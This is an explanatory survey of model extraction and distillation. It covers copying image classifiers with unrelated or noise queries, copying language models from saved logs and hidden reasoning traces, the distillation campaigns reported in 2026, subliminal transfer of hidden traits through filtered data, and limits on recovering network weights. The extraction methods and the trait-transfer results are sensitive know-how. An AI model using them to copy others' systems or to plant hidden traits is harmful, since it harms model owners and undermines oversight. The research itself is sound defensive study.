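Unrelated photographs can also work when the substitute is not pretrained. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* trained its substitutes from random weights, querying the targets with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and receiving only hard labels. On CIFAR-10, the substitute agreed with its target 81.57% of the time.

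### Random noise

The same study also queried the targets with 100,000 images of uniform random noise. The figures measure each copy's agreement with its target on real test images.

| Target's task | ImageNet photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.81% | about 20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.17% | 17.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.57% | 10.6% |
| German traffic signs | 91.42% | 45.53% |

Noise failed because the targets gave most of it the same few labels. The digit classifier labeled most of the noise "6", and the CIFAR-10 classifier labeled most of it "frog". A substitute trained almost entirely on inputs labeled "frog" learns to predict "frog", so on a test set with ten equally sized classes it will agree with a good target on about one image in ten.

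A target may even classify noise with high confidence. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found that their CIFAR-10 target gave its top class a probability above 90% for 59% of noise images.

Soft labels can improve a substitute when most of the queries are noise. Shafran and colleagues used 500 of the target's 50,000 training images and filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with noise. The substitute's accuracy was 26.43% with hard labels and 47.24% with soft labels. With 5,000 training images and the rest noise, accuracy was 81.31% with hard labels and 82.56% with soft labels, slightly more than the 79.21% from the 5,000 images alone.

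Results differ for text. Shafran and colleagues also copied a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. They tried strings of random letters, random sequences of real words, and Wikipedia sentences as filler. Random letters helped much less than the other two. The target classified the random word sequences with high confidence. These sequences are meaningless but contain many of the words in the target's training data, whereas random pixels have nothing comparable in common with photographs.

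### Adding a few of the target's own images

Shafran and colleagues doubt that unrelated data helps copiers as much as others claim. They think a copier's success depends mainly on how much data it has from the target's own distribution, which they call prior knowledge. To test this, they gave copiers different shares of the target's training set, without labels, and let them query the target only on those inputs and receive soft labels.

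| Share of training data | CIFAR-10 | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| The target itself | 95.54% | 83.64% |

They then added other inputs to each query set until it was the size of the full training set. On CIFAR-10 these were noise, house numbers from SVHN, or photographs from CIFAR-100. The added inputs improved accuracy by up to 50% for a copier with 1% of the training data, while a copier with half the training data improved by at most 1.4%. They saw the same pattern in a similar test on three of Orekondy and colleagues' targets, using ImageNet for the added inputs. They suggest that ImageNet helped most on the datasets of objects and indoor scenes because it resembles them.

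The gain at 50% is small partly because the copier was already at 92.09%, only 3.45 points below the target, so an extra 1.4% closes about two-fifths of the gap. At the low end, 500 training images plus 49,500 pictures of house numbers gave 75.33%, not far below the 79.21% from 5,000 training images alone. House numbers have little to do with animals and vehicles, so this is evidence that unrelated photographs can help. They are much less useful per image, though, since adding 49,500 of them helped nearly as much as adding 4,500 training images.

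### Are the target's answers better than ordinary labels?

Shafran and colleagues compared soft labels, hard labels and true labels for copiers who had only training data. The substitutes reached nearly the same accuracy with all three and learned at about the same speed, except that soft labels helped a little when the copier had only 5% of the data. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the target acts as a "labeling oracle", which saves the copier from labelling the data and passes on little else.

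The experiment's design may have favoured this conclusion. The copiers queried the target on its own training images, where a large network's answers are often nearly the same as the true labels. Unseen images of the same kind might have led to larger differences. Shafran and colleagues also focused on accuracy, whereas the target's answers matter most to a copier who wants to reproduce its mistakes.

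When the queries are unrelated to the target's training data, it matters much more whether the target returns probabilities (soft labels) or only labels (hard labels). With 500 training images and house numbers as filler, soft labels gave 75.33% and hard labels 68.14%. Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison of published attacks lists a much larger gap for *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, which copied a CIFAR-10 target with 100,000 unrelated images. The substitute reached 88.2% accuracy with probabilities and 53.6% with labels alone.

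The reason is probably that a house number has no correct label among ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A hard label such as "truck" carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and on an odd input it may be close to arbitrary. A soft label gives nine independent numbers, which show how strongly the target associates the image with each class. Hard labels can still be enough if there are very many of them, as in the *Copycat CNN* experiments.

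### Targets that give false answers on unfamiliar inputs

Unrelated queries work only if the target's behaviour on them is connected to its behaviour on the real task. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that divides points (x, y) by the line y = αx, where α = 1. The values of x run from 0 to 100, but the real task involves only points with x between 20 and 80. A copier who finds the boundary at x = 10, outside the task region, learns that α = 1 and so also knows the boundary at x = 50.

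Now suppose the target uses a different line outside the task region, say y = 30 − x for x below 20. A copier who finds the boundary at x = 5 and x = 15 gets heights of 25 and 15. Extending the line through those points to x = 50 gives −20, but the real boundary there is at 50. Adding one line on each side of the task region raises the number of unknowns from one to five, because each new line has its own slope and intercept. Adding two on each side raises it to nine. By Shafran and colleagues' count, the copier needs at least 2, 6 and 10 data points for one, five and nine unknowns. A copier who doesn't know where the task region lies has to explore the whole range.

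To test the idea on real networks, they altered their targets to answer in this way:

1. The target computes its probabilities at temperature 2. If the highest exceeds a threshold, it returns its real answer.
2. Otherwise, a second network computes the input's features, and the program finds the nearest of 50 reference points, five for each CIFAR-10 class.
3. Each reference point has a fixed false class. The program draws logits from a distribution fitted to the target's real outputs for that class and returns them.

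The false answers therefore look like real ones, and similar inputs tend to get the same false class. With these targets, the extra queries helped less or not at all, and some substitutes did worse than if the copier had queried only its prior data. Copiers with the least prior data lost the most. The substitutes also matched the false answers more often than chance, so they had used some of their capacity to learn them. The effect was weaker for the language model when the filler was real words or Wikipedia sentences, because the target was confident about those and returned its real answers.

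Some of this damage occurred because the altered CIFAR-10 target also gave false answers to real test images that fell below the threshold.

| Threshold | Real test images given false answers | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 2.3% |

At the strictest thresholds the target was no longer worth copying, and the copier was probably also getting false answers for its own CIFAR-10 images. Only the 75% setting comes close to isolating the effect of unrelated queries. Shafran and colleagues present the alteration as a test of their hypothesis, not as a defence.

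The experiment supports their reading that, in principle, a target can solve its task well while a copier learns little from its answers to other inputs. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such targets. Orekondy and colleagues copied networks trained in the usual way, and 60,000 general photographs were enough to copy an eye-disease classifier most of the way, with no classes in common. So varied real photographs seem to work for copying ordinary networks even when they are unrelated to the target's task, though the copier needs many more queries and gets a less accurate copy. Random noise images are an exception, and an owner could create others by deliberately altering the target's answers.

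### Similar and synthetic images

Images of the same classes from another source fall between the target's own data and unrelated data. Oliynyk and colleagues queried CIFAR-10 targets with three kinds of image, using the same number of queries for each: CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a harder dataset with the same ten classes) and synthetic images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The figures below are for fixed, randomly chosen queries with hard labels. The target was a ResNet trained from scratch to 93.61% accuracy, and the substitute was a pretrained 18-layer ResNet.

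| Fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.50% | 91.01% | 93.40% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.49% | 84.69% | 89.64% |
| Synthetic images | 66.32% | 73.40% | 77.28% |

They attribute the gap between the last two rows to the difficulty of the images. To judge difficulty, they held out some images from each source and compared the substitute's fidelity on them with its fidelity on the real test set. After 45,000 queries, the CINIC-10 substitute scored 77.88% on held-out CINIC-10 images and 89.64% on the real task, so the CINIC-10 images are harder than the real ones. The synthetic substitute scored 92.94% on held-out synthetic images but only 77.28% on the real task. A copier without real test data would therefore underestimate the first substitute's fidelity and overestimate the second's.

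Oliynyk and colleagues recommend query data at least as complex as the target's training data. This makes sense because easy images probably lie far from the boundaries between classes and so provide little information about where those boundaries are. But the evidence comes from one set of photographs and one set of generated pictures, which differ in realism as well as difficulty. Oliynyk and colleagues note that their advice still needs testing on unrelated data.

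Oliynyk and colleagues generated the synthetic images from prompts such as "duck photo" and "black horse photo". They used 31 kinds of bird for the bird class alone, because the prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour. For aircraft they wrote "plane" because "airplane" always gave the same type of aircraft in flight. They call the attack data-free, but the copier has to know the class names and gets a great deal of knowledge from the image generator.

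More synthetic images did not always raise fidelity. Against a pretrained target, fidelity was 72.14% with 5,000 queries, 69.16% with 20,000 and 74.00% with 45,000. The paper's headline result, more than 75% fidelity from 10,000 synthetic queries, relied on adaptive selection. With 10,000 fixed queries, fidelity was 70.6% to 73.4% across the three targets. Ten thousand queries is a small budget for copying a network without real images. Among the earlier attacks of this kind that the paper lists, the best one using only hard labels reached 87.93% accuracy with 8 million queries, while 45,000 fixed synthetic images gave 77.10% accuracy against a somewhat weaker target.

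### Is it cheaper than labelling?

Shafran and colleagues argue that copying for accuracy makes sense only if it costs less than training a model honestly. They estimate that labeling the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 by hand would cost $2,000 to $2,400. A copier who needs 20 million synthetic queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. One who needs only 3,000 images from the target's distribution could pay up to 80 cents per query, although on CIFAR-10 the copy would be much less accurate than the target.

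Fixed sets of unrelated photographs look better on this test than Shafran and colleagues' general conclusion suggests. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of image-recognition services at $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so 60,000 queries would cost $60 to $120. The copier gets a less accurate model for a small fraction of the cost of labelling. The saving should be largest where labels need an expert, as in Shafran and colleagues' example of medical data. In Orekondy and colleagues' experiments, however, copying with unrelated photographs worked least well on the medical target.

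## What does a fixed set of prompts pass on from one language model to another?

An image classifier answers a query with a label or a list of probabilities, while a language model answers with text, and the service that runs it chooses each word partly at random. Someone who copies the model from saved replies therefore works from samples of its behaviour, which makes it harder to judge whether the copy is good.

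### A reply is many small answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The service draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply ends. A 500-token reply therefore contains 500 samples of the model's output, each for a slightly different input.

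Each of those answers contains much less information than soft labels would. Pythia, a family of small open language models, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so a soft label would list 50,304 probabilities at every step. The copier gets only one token per step, which carries at most log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.6 bits.

A sampled token is not a hard label either. Suppose the target gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A hard label would name the first token every time. Sampling produces it about six times in ten, so over many repeats the frequencies approach the probabilities. The usual loss for training on text makes use of this. For a prompt x and a reply y₁, …, yₙ, it is

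L = −Σₜ ln S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where S(yₜ | …) is the probability that the substitute gives to the token that the target produced. Averaged over the target's random draws, each term equals the cross-entropy between the target's probabilities and the substitute's, which is the loss a copier with soft labels would use. So with unlimited replies, sampled text and soft labels lead to the same substitute. But most stretches of text occur only once in a real collection of replies, and if the target happened to draw the token with probability 0.1, the copier has no way of knowing that it was unlikely. Only similar passages elsewhere can correct the impression.

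Sampling also makes fidelity hard to measure. Two runs of the target in the example pick the same token with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so even a perfect copy would match it less than half the time. If two identical models agreed on each token with probability 0.9, they would write the same 100-token reply about once in 38,000 attempts. Researchers who copy language models therefore mostly report scores on tests of particular skills, and these scores are closer to task accuracy than to fidelity.

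### Why a saved log is non-adaptive

A log of prompts and replies is a non-adaptive query set because it is complete before the copier starts training. Copiers use such logs in practice. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models.

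The people in those conversations usually adapted their messages to the model's replies, but they did so for their own purposes, not to fill gaps in the substitute. For the copier, the log is therefore like a sample of inputs that someone else chose, and the substitute can learn only from what those people happened to ask. A log from a customer-service tool, for example, will contain many refund requests and few geometry questions.

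Some popular training methods need adaptive queries. In on-policy distillation, the substitute generates text and the target supplies its next-token probabilities for that text. A copier can also have the target grade the substitute's attempts at a task. In both cases, the queries depend on what the substitute has already learned from the target.

### Early copies of language models

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, copied classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Developers adapted BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. The classifiers judged whether a film review was positive, whether one sentence followed from another, or which words in a passage answered a question. Krishna and colleagues queried them with random sequences of words or text from Wikipedia, then fine-tuned a public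 copy of BERT on the classifiers' outputs.

The random words worked surprisingly well. The substitute reached about 90% accuracy on film reviews, compared with the target's 93%, and about 76% on sentence pairs, compared with 86%. Random words were less effective for copying the target's ability to answer questions about a passage, and Wikipedia text did clearly better on that task. The queries cost at most a few hundred dollars per task.

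The queries were text, but these targets returned probabilities or positions in a passage. Both target and substitute started from published BERT weights, so the substitute only had to learn from the queries what fine-tuning had added, as with Orekondy and colleagues' pretrained image networks.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly replies from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had picked up its confident, well-organised manner without its accuracy. Fine-tuning brought little or no improvement on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, except on kinds of task that the training replies covered heavily.

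The result makes sense because every reply in the log is an example of ChatGPT's style, so a few thousand are enough to learn it, whereas a fact about chemistry appears only in the replies that mention it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would take either an unwieldy amount of imitation data or a more capable starting model.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Both of those things have since become available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body of leading AI developers, likewise lists the number of replies collected and the computing power for training among the things that determine what a substitute can do. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the three Chinese companies it accused had collected very large numbers of replies, and that each had concentrated on particular skills. In September the NSA, CISA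 and FBI published their own list of skills.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic | Skills copied from US models, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, replies to political questions that would pass censorship | legal work, question answering, writing from reasoning drafts, agent functions |
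| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agent reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | software engineering, mathematics |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use | reasoning, software engineering |

An agent here is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running programs and reading the results. The agencies also accuse Alibaba of copying software engineering and customer-service dialogue, and StepFun of copying coding and agent functions. They put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

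The number of exchanges does not measure what the new models gained. Anthropic lists skills that the prompts targeted, but it does not compare the companies' models with versions trained without Claude's replies. The agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but R1 appeared in early 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, in which case the copying went on for longer than they say.

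China rejected the charges the day after the agencies published them. The Commerce Ministry called them groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. In a fuller statement, translated in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said American developers have disclosed using it on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware mentions one such case, a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model with Moonshot's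 Kimi K2.5 and other models. Such examples support the ministry's point that the practice is common, but they aren't evidence about whether the alleged campaigns took place.

### Final answers, summaries and full reasoning

Much of what a current model writes never reaches the user. Before answering, it generates a long working-out, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and services such as OpenAI's show only a summary, partly to make copying harder. If z is the trace, the target's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is

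T(y | x) = Σ_z T(z | x) T(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every trace the model might have written. A copier with only x and y has to find some working-out of their own that leads from one to the other. A copier who also has z can train on each step of it, and there are often far more tokens in z than in y.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal experiment on how much difference it makes to train a substitute on the target's exact reasoning traces. The target was a model of the company's Astra class, which worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. The experimenters made two substitutes from the same pretrained model. They fine-tuned one on what users can normally see: the target's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. They gave the other the exact reasoning traces. Both substitutes then went through a light round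 of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions.

The experimenters scored the substitutes on two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browser components. The other test, from *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), consists of long software-security tasks. The scores below are percentages from OpenAI's chart, as given in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The token budget is a weighted count of how much the substitute could write per task.

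| Test | Stage | Token budget | Substitute trained on summaries | Substitute trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | largest (about 520,000) | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | largest | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| ExploitBench | after reinforcement learning | largest | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | after reinforcement learning | largest | 30.6 | 38.4 |
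| ExploitBench | after reinforcement learning | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |

With the largest budget, the full traces helped on both tests. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the substitute with full traces usually did better after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it stayed ahead only at that budget. At smaller budgets, it may have run out of tokens because it had learned to reason at the target's length, while the other substitute had learned from shorter texts.

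Reinforcement learning made more difference than the traces did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the substitute trained on summaries by 29.1 points, and the remaining gap between the two substitutes was 7.8 points. So a copier who lacks the traces can make up much of the loss with training that needs no further answers from the target. The experiment can't establish how much of the 30.6% came from the target, because it compares two kinds of training data with each other and not with an undistilled model.

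OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. That fits the results at the largest budget, which is probably the one that matters most to a determined attacker. But the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the evidence comes from one starting model and one training recipe, though it plans to test others. The experiment also suggests that logs of legitimate work can be dangerous. The training tasks were all legitimate programming and defence, but the skill carried over to tests that included attacking software.

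### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pass on a trait that has no visible connection with the prompts. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a preference for owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed any reply that referred to the trait. When they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists, it showed the same preference. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were of different kinds.

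Cloud and colleagues explain this with an argument about gradients. Suppose target and substitute both start from weights θ₀. The target's owner takes one small training step that gives it the trait, which moves it to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction that lowers the trait loss fastest. The trait loss measures how far a model is from having the trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on the query inputs with respect to its weights. For small ε, the target's answers differ from the substitute's by about εJΔ. If the copier trains on half the squared error with learning rate α, the substitute's first step is

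αε JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this step and the target's direction is

Δ · (αε JᵀJΔ) = αε ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so to first order the substitute's step either lowers the trait loss or leaves it unchanged. This argument holds for any query inputs, including number lists or noise, but it requires the substitute and the target to have started from the same weights. If they started from different weights, most of the difference between their answers has nothing to do with the trait, and the overlap is no longer guaranteed to be nonnegative.

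#### A version with handwritten digits

The same thing happens in a network small enough to examine closely. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which the "trait" is the ability to read MNIST digits. The network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 13 outputs. Ten outputs are the logits for the digits, and the other three, called auxiliary logits, don't represent anything.

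1. Kitkana and Arora trained the target on 50,000 digit images, using only the ten digit logits in the loss.
2. They started the substitute from the target's initial random weights.
3. They trained the substitute to match the target's three auxiliary logits on 60,000 images of uniform random noise.
4. They tested the substitute's ten digit logits on real digits.

The substitute was trained without any digits or answers about digits. It classified 55.28% of the test digits correctly on average over 100 runs, with a range of 26% to 76%, while guessing would score about 10%. In the earlier experiment that queried a digit classifier with noise, the substitute agreed with its target only about 20% of the time, but that substitute was trained on hard labels and started from its own random weights.

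The loss in step 3 doesn't involve the digit logits, so the last-layer weights that produce them keep their random starting values. All of the substitute's skill comes from its hidden layers, which moved towards the target's. The unchanged last layer can use their output because the target's last layer was trained from the same random values. On ordinary test images, by contrast, Stanton and colleagues found that starting from the target's initial weights did not improve fidelity.

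The gradient argument covers a single small step, but real training takes hundreds. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients throughout training, one for matching the auxiliary logits and one for classifying digits, to see whether they pointed the same way. The dot product of the gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine of the angle between them was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two random directions in the space of the network's 270,093 weights and biases typically have a cosine of around 0.002 in magnitude. The alignment is therefore weak, but several times larger than chance would give.

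To test whether this small overlap caused the learning, they removed it. Whenever the two gradients overlapped positively, they replaced the matching gradient g_m with

g_m − (g_m · g_d / ‖g_d‖²) g_d

where g_d is the gradient for classifying digits. The substitute learned to match the auxiliary logits as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.14%. A milder remedy, which holds the auxiliary outputs near their starting values early in training, left accuracy at 48.97%. The exact removal needs the digit gradient, so it works only for someone who already knows which trait to look for.

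#### What the trait looks like inside a language model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait in the activations, the numbers that a network passes from layer to layer. They gave the target its trait through an instruction such as "You love cats" and measured the average change in its activations. Adding this change, called a steering vector, to the activations of an unmodified model makes that model favour cats too. Fine-tuning the substitute on the target's number lists shifted its activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing the shift removed more than half of the cat-loving behaviour. When they instead removed the vector from the target while it was writing the lists, the trait hardly passed on.

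Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree only in part. In their experiments, a substitute acquired something like a steering vector if the target had received its trait through one, but not if the target had received it through an instruction. The two groups used different models and calculated their vectors differently, so it isn't clear which result is more general. Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both target and substitute, which made the change in animal preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If meaningful associations carried the trait (for example, if a model that loves cats wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives), noise should have obscured them. The researchers infer that accidental connections in the weights carry the trait,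 and that the two models must share a starting point because models that started differently would have different accidental connections.

#### Is a shared starting point necessary?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo showed that it isn't. They used families of small models whose developers had varied one thing at a time: the random starting weights, the order of the training data, or the data itself. In each test, a target with a favourite animal wrote number lists, and a substitute trained on the filtered lists. They compared the substitute's probability of naming the animal with that of control substitutes, which had trained on lists from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of substitutes that beat every control, and the median gain among those that did.

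| Relation between target and substitute | Beat every control | Median gain among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
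| OLMo: different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia of two different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so the trait can pass between models that share neither starting weights nor training text. The effect is usually weak, and the typical gain between unlike models is smaller than the medians, which leave out all the runs that failed to beat the controls. These results are compatible with the gradient argument, which shows only that shared starting weights are enough for transfer. In Pythia, sharing starting weights helped more than sharing data order, but in OLMo, sharing a collection of text helped slightly more than sharing starting weights.

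Part of the signal is how often the target writes each number. Tang and colleagues built lists by drawing each number independently, at the frequencies found in the target's own lists. In Pythia, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference between copies of the same model. In OLMo, they passed on 5% to 36%, so more of the signal there lay in the order of the numbers or in their relation to the prompt.

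When a company trains its own model on a rival's replies, the two models start from different weights, as in the unlike pairs. But the replies would be mostly prose and code, which can carry more than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed from one model family to another through ordinary text, even after filtering.

Tang and colleagues also ran an on-policy version, where the substitute wrote the text and the target returned next-token probabilities. The substitute picked up the trait in fewer training steps than with number lists, because the target's probabilities reflected its preference even when the text had nothing to do with animals. Words related to the target's favourite animal ranked among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as they did in the unbiased model. When the researchers left 43 animal-name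 tokens out of the loss, transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not reach zero. A service that returned its top ten probabilities could therefore reveal a preference that never appeared in its replies.

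## Can answers on a finite set of inputs determine the weights?

A copier who wants the target's weights, and not just its behaviour, faces two obstacles. Some changes to the weights, called symmetries, leave the network's output the same on every input, so no number of queries can detect them. Other changes alter the output only on inputs that the copier never sent, so a better query set can expose them.

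### Different weights, same function

Take a network with one input, one output and two hidden neurons:

T(x) = 2 g(x + 1) − 3 g(2x − 1)

The table changes its weights in three ways and works out the output at x = 1.

| Activation | Change | Network | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | None | 2 max(0, x + 1) − 3 max(0, 2x − 1) | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| ReLU | Swap the neurons | −3 max(0, 2x − 1) + 2 max(0, x + 1) | −3 + 4 = 1 |
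| ReLU | Scale the first neuron by 4 | 0.5 max(0, 4x + 4) − 3 max(0, 2x − 1) | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| tanh | None | 2 tanh(x + 1) − 3 tanh(2x − 1) | −0.357 |
| tanh | Flip the first neuron's signs | −2 tanh(−x − 1) − 3 tanh(2x − 1) | −0.357 |

Swapping neurons within a hidden layer leaves the network's output unchanged for any activation function, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! ≈ 10^1166 equivalent orders.

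Because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c does not change the network's output. The copier can therefore never determine the scale of any hidden neuron. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of a tanh neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. The smooth activation function that Beiser and colleagues used has neither of these symmetries, so the only remaining one is reordering the hidden neurons.

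A service that returns less than the logits adds further symmetries. If it returns probabilities, the copier can't detect whether the same amount has been added to all of a hidden neuron's weights to the classes, because this shifts every logit equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If it returns only hard labels, the copier also can't detect whether all the weights and biases of the last layer have been doubled.

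ReLU networks can have less obvious symmetries too. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, give this example:

max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 1) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) − 1

The networks max(0, −x) + max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) − 1 both equal −x below 0, zero between 0 and 1, and x − 1 above 1, but no reordering or positive scaling of neurons turns one into the other. Reversing the input of a ReLU neuron changes its output by a linear term, because max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z. Reversing both neurons here gives the linear terms −x and x − 1, which add up to −1, the output bias of the second network.

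Stock and Gribonval exclude such cases with a condition they call irreducibility. For a network with one hidden layer, one input and one output, it requires that no group of hidden neurons has products of incoming and outgoing weight that add up to zero. In the example, the products on the left-hand side are −1 and 1, so the condition fails. For T they are 2 and −6, which add up to −4, so T is irreducible.

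They also exclude "twins", which are neurons in the same layer whose incoming weights and biases are proportional. If two neurons both compute max(0, x + 1), with outgoing weights 2 and 3, the output depends only on their sum, 5.

### Different functions, same answers

Suppose the target is max(0, x + 1) and every query lies between 0 and 1. The substitute max(0, x + 3) − 2 matches the target on every query, since both equal x + 1 there, but at x = −2 the target gives 0 and the substitute gives −1. Any function max(0, x + c) − (c − 1) with c at least 0 also matches on every query, so infinitely many substitutes fit the answers. More queries between 0 and 1 would not rule out any of them, because the target's kink is at −1 and the answers all lie on a straight line unless the copier also queries below −1.

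In a larger network, all the ReLU neurons that are on for every query merge into a single linear map. Suppose 100 hidden neurons are always on in a network with 784 inputs and ten outputs. They have 100 × (784 + 1 + 10) = 79,500 weights and biases, or 79,400 unknowns after allowing for scaling. Together they add a linear function of the input to each logit, and the answers can determine at most the 10 × 785 = 7,850 numbers that define those functions. A neuron that is off for every query adds nothing to any answer, so the copier learns only that its pre-activation is never positive on those inputs.

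Even if every neuron is active on some queries and inactive on others, the answers may not distinguish the individual neurons. Beiser and colleagues illustrate a case with two-dimensional inputs where one substitute neuron fits two target neurons perfectly because the samples are badly placed. In a simple version, the target is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) and every query has x₁ = x₂. The single neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂) gives the same answers on these queries, but at (1, −1) it gives 0 where the target gives 1.

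Smooth activation functions such as tanh avoid this problem in theory, because tanh is never exactly flat or exactly straight. In practice, rounding brings the problem back. For example, tanh(10) is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ below 1, which single precision rounds to exactly 1.

If an input feature has the same value v in every query, the answers cannot determine its weight, whatever the activation function. A neuron's weight w on that feature and its bias b enter the pre-activation only as wv + b. With v = 1, a weight of 2 and a bias of 1 give the same result as a weight of 0 and a bias of 3. With v = 0, the weight has no effect.

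MNIST digits leave the corners of the image blank, so MNIST queries don't determine the weights from those pixels. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) recover weights by training several substitute networks and looking for weight vectors that the substitutes share. The substitutes' weights from the corner pixels keep their random starting values, so before comparing neurons, they removed the uninformative pixels with Boruta, a statistical method for finding which input features matter. The method closely recovers the weights from the remaining pixels, but not from the removed ones.

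Beiser and colleagues changed the queries by adding random noise to every pixel, between 0 and 1 for one set of images and between −1 and 0 for another. They wanted the pre-activations to vary more, but the noise also ensures that no pixel is constant, so every first-layer weight can affect the answers.

### Networks that need an enormous number of queries

A copier might hope that some large, varied query set would expose any network. Jagielski and colleagues show that this is impossible by constructing networks that return zero almost everywhere. The building block is a bump made of three ReLU neurons:

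B(x) = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − b) − 2 max(0, x − (a + b)/2)

The bump is zero outside the range from a to b and rises to (b − a)/2 in the middle. Multiplying it by 2/(b − a) makes the peak 1. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the scaled bump is 1 at x = 0.5, 0.5 at x = 0.45, and zero at x = 0.7. The paper's proof omits the factor of 2, so the peak is 1/2 and the final network is zero everywhere once it combines two or more bumps.

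The construction gives k of the inputs a scaled bump each, adds up the bumps and applies one more ReLU:

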